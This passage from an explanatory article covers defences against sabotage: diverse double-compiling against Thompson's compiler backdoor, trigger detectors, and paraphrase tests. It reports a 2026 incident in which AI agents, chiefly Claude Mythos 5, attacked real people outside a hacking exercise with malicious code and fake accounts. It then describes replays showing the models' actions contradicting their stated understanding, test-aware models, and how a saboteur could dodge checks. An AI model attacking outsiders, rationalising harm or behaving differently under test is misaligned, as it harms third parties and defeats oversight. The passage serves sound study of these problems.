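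Thompson's compiler fails this test. The tester never runs A while making B₁ and B₂, so A can't insert anything into them. B₂ is therefore clean and differs from A.

| Test | Honest compiler | Thompson's compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles its own source | Reproduces itself | Reproduces itself |
| Diverse double-compiling | B₂ is identical to A | B₂ differs from A |

The second compilation removes the differences that come from how T writes instructions. T can even produce code for another type of processor. B₁ would then run on that processor but still generate the same instructions as A. The comparator therefore only has to check whether two files are identical, a test that doesn't work for translations or summaries.

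Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), contains a formal proof and applies the method to four compilers, including GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. It also covers compilers built by a different "parent" compiler rather than by themselves. In that case, T first compiles the parent's source, and the result then compiles the source of the compiler under test.

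### What a match proves

If B₂ and A are identical, and the method's assumptions hold, then A contains nothing that its source doesn't describe. This is much stronger than passing a paraphrase test, where two wrong answers can easily agree. Here the tester has a separate description of what A should do, the source code, and can turn it into the exact file that an untampered A must match.

The result does not show whether the source is safe. If somebody wrote the password trick openly into s, both compilers would reproduce it and the files would match. But a reviewer could find it by reading the source, which was impossible with Thompson's attack. The result also applies only to the copy of A that the tester compared, and somebody could give another user a different copy.

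A mismatch proves less than a match. It can mean sabotage, but it can also mean that one of these assumptions is false:

- T interprets the language features used in s in the same way as A does;
- the settings and other inputs that affect the output are the same in both compilations;
- the compiler is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output.

Even a time stamp in the compiled file would cause a false alarm. When Wheeler tried the method on the Tiny C Compiler, he had to deal with problems with 8-bit values and certain high-precision constants before he could interpret the comparison. A match needs no further explanation, but an investigator has to trace every difference to its cause.

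### The second compiler

Wheeler uses "trusted" in a narrow sense. T may be slow, and it may even contain sabotage, as long as that sabotage doesn't affect this test in the same way as sabotage in A would. For example, the test would still work if T secretly damaged banking software. But if T recognised the source of A and inserted Thompson's two changes, the outputs would match and the test would miss the attack.

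That is less likely if T is a separate implementation, ideally one that no version of A has ever compiled. A compiler older than A is a good choice, because its makers could hardly have included triggers for a program that did not exist yet. Wheeler recommends using original media rather than a copy from the internet, which an attacker could have altered. An earlier version of A is a weak choice, since somebody may have corrupted an ancestor of both.

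The tester can also run the compilations on another type of computer, or repeat the test with more compilers. An attacker would then have to corrupt all of them in compatible ways. A single trusted organisation could run these tests and publish digital fingerprints of the files that passed, so users could check their own copies.

T has to be correct on only one program, the source of A. This makes the method less demanding than running several versions of a program on every input and relying on them to fail independently. The reliance on source code is also why the method doesn't carry over to checking one language model against another. A language model has no source code that states what it should answer, so a second model can only supply another answer, and the two may share the same errors.

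Diverse double-compiling could still help with software that an AI system writes. If an AI agent supplied a compiler along with its source code, the method could show that the two correspond. Somebody would still have to review the source, but they could be sure that it matched the compiler they had been given.

### Disturbing the trigger

Wheeler describes a further precaution that works like a paraphrase test. Before T compiles the source of A, a tester can rewrite that source without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables, reordering statements where the order doesn't matter, or adding operations whose results are never used. Even a change in spacing can be enough if the trigger depends on spacing. If T is corrupted, its trigger might then fail to match the source of A, and T would compile it correctly.

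The same idea applies to language models that read code. If a model reviews a program for security flaws, renaming a variable must not change its verdict. A tester can automate such changes and be nearly certain that they are harmless, which is harder with English. A changed verdict could mean that the old name was a trigger, but it could also be an ordinary mistake.

Testers can use rewording of text in two ways. As a test, they submit both the original and the reworded input and compare the answers. As a filter, they submit only the reworded input, perhaps after translating it into another language and back. A filter can prevent harm without anyone noticing the trigger, but it can also damage innocent inputs, as when a paraphrase of a multiple-choice option turned a pair of terms into a description. If the suspect model does the rewording, it may keep the trigger, so a separate program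 should do it.

An answer that stays the same when it should change sometimes reveals a trigger. STRIP, a detector for image classifiers that Gao and colleagues published in 2019, blends each incoming picture with a series of unrelated pictures. The classification of a clean picture varies from blend to blend, but if the picture carries a trigger, such as a small pattern stamped in one corner, the classifier keeps giving the answer that the attacker chose. When set to wrongly reject 1% of clean pictures, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of those with triggers.

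Harmless rewording shouldn't change a correct answer, so a change is suspicious. Heavy disturbance should destroy the evidence for an answer, so it is suspicious if the answer stays the same. A tester can't interpret either result without knowing how strong the disturbance was.

ONION, a filter for text classifiers that Qi and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes individual words instead of rewording the whole input. It tests each word by deleting it and using a language model to measure how much more natural the sentence becomes. If the improvement is large, ONION removes the word before passing the text to the classifier. This suits triggers that are strange words inserted into normal sentences. ONION can also remove unusual names and technical terms, which may change the meaning.

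Both methods were designed for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A model that writes a page of code or translates a contract can produce many acceptable outputs, so the comparator problems described earlier also apply here.

Low error rates can also be misleading when triggers are rare. Suppose ten inputs in a million contain a trigger, and a detector catches all ten but also flags 1% of clean inputs. It raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine.

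### How many rewordings are enough

Some triggers survive rewording. If a trigger survives each rewording with probability q, and the rewordings are independent, then n of them break it at least once with probability

1 − qⁿ.

With q = 0.9 and five rewordings, the probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the trigger always survives rewording, q is 1 and the probability is zero, however many rewordings the tester tries.

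More rewordings also cause more false alarms. The table assumes that each rewording changes the answer to an innocent question 5% of the time, again independently:

| Rewordings | Trigger broken at least once | Innocent answer changed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 29 | 95% | 77% |

A tester who wanted a 95% chance of breaking the trigger would therefore get a false alarm on about three quarters of questions without a trigger. Requiring several changed answers before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms but would also miss triggers that broke only once.

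The assumption of independence matters even more. An average survival rate of 90% could mean that every trigger has a one-in-ten chance of breaking each time, or that nine triggers in ten always survive and the tenth always breaks. In the second case, five rewordings would break only 10% of triggers, rather than the 41% expected under independence, and a hundred rewordings would do no better. An experiment that reports only the average for single rewordings can't distinguish the two cases. Since a saboteur would prefer a trigger that always survives, the worst case is more informative than the average.

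A test can break a trigger without revealing the sabotage. The comparator has to detect a difference between the two answers, and somebody has to work out why they differ. Wheeler warns that a malfunctioning attack on a compiler often looks like a mysterious defect, which programmers may simply work around. He adds that an attacker can include many narrow triggers, so that some still work when others fail. Language models often change their answers for innocent reasons, so a tester could easily dismiss a broken trigger as one more inconsistency.

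### Changed details in a replayed incident

A tester can also change a detail that *should* alter what a system does. The most thorough recent example involves harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise in which models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network while also having access to the real internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Nine of those were among the 43 runs by Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were switched off for the test.

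In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", which suggested that it attacked them because it thought they were part of the simulation.

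*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by replaying the incident with altered information. When a model's working record grows too large during a long task, the system replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications. Some were statements that the model was on the live public internet, that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets, that the attack would affect real people, or that attacking the project would not help to solve the exercise. Others removed details that the model had cited as signs of a simulation.

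The task, the model's tools and most of the record of its earlier work stayed the same. From each edited summary, the researchers did two things:

- they let the model continue, with a simulator producing the results of its actions so that nothing reached the real internet;
- they asked it directly whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

In metamorphic terms, the model should have stopped attacking when given the clarifications, and its answers should have matched what it did.

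The answers changed as they should. After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But with all 16 clarifications in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. A tester who had only asked questions would have concluded that Mythos 5 understood the situation and would stop.

The researchers then added a section to the summary, headed with an instruction not to attack, repeating that the maintainers were real people outside the exercise. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs. That is a serious failure, but the instruction stopped the other 22, so the summary had some effect on the model's conduct. The summary also still listed the attack among its planned next steps. Järviniemi and colleagues note that limits on a task would usually appear in the main instructions, not in a summary. The replays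 don't establish how often Mythos 5 would have ignored the same instruction there.

Other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often attacked after saying that it would. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack.

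The same question also got different answers at different times. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, and it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this. Claude Opus 5 reviewed what the model had seen in the 25 runs and judged that in 18 it counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise, in one it supported a link, and in six it did neither.

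Mythos 5 often defended its answers with bad arguments. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish its task. They call their evidence for the cause indirect because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model.

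These replays show that comparing a model's answers with one another can miss a contradiction between its answers and its actions. Finding that contradiction required a realistic copy of the task and a way to let the model act safely. However, the replays tested what the model did, and nobody had hidden a trigger in Mythos 5 for the researchers to find.

### Models that suspect a test

A replay can mislead if the model detects that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it so often reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. In a larger experiment with 100 invented hacking exercises, it stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It still tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. Those runs don't show how it would have behaved if it had thought the outsider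 was real.

Suspecting a test can also make a model look safer. Claude Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos 5, tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Both were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were being tested for good behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The newer models may be safer or just better at recognising the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently separate the two explanations.

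Rewording the exercise would not show how the model behaves outside tests if every version still looked like a test. A model that can detect tests could behave well on a hundred such versions and still behave differently in ordinary use.

### The missing experiment

To measure how often a check catches sabotage, a researcher needs a system known to commit it, just as mutation analysis needs programs with known faults. Wheeler used a corrupted Lisp compiler, and the classifier studies used models with deliberately planted triggers. No published experiment appears to do this for the checks people would use on a language model's translations, code or advice. Such an experiment would take a model that deliberately produces subtle errors, have it carry out both legs of a round trip or answer reworded questions, and count how many of the errors the check caught.

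*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. That is encouraging about those models, but without confirmed cases, the results can't be used to measure how often consistency checks catch sabotage. UK AISI also cautions that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success, which the method might not detect.

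Catch rates for accidental errors are a poor guide to catch rates for sabotage. Oksanen's direct checker found 96% of weakened obligations because he had trained it on that kind of error, yet it missed every case in which "Nm" became "N". A saboteur who learned this would change the units. If the saboteur also did the back-translation, the 30% catch rate for weakened obligations would be too high, because the model behind that figure restored the "must" by accident, and a saboteur would do it on purpose.
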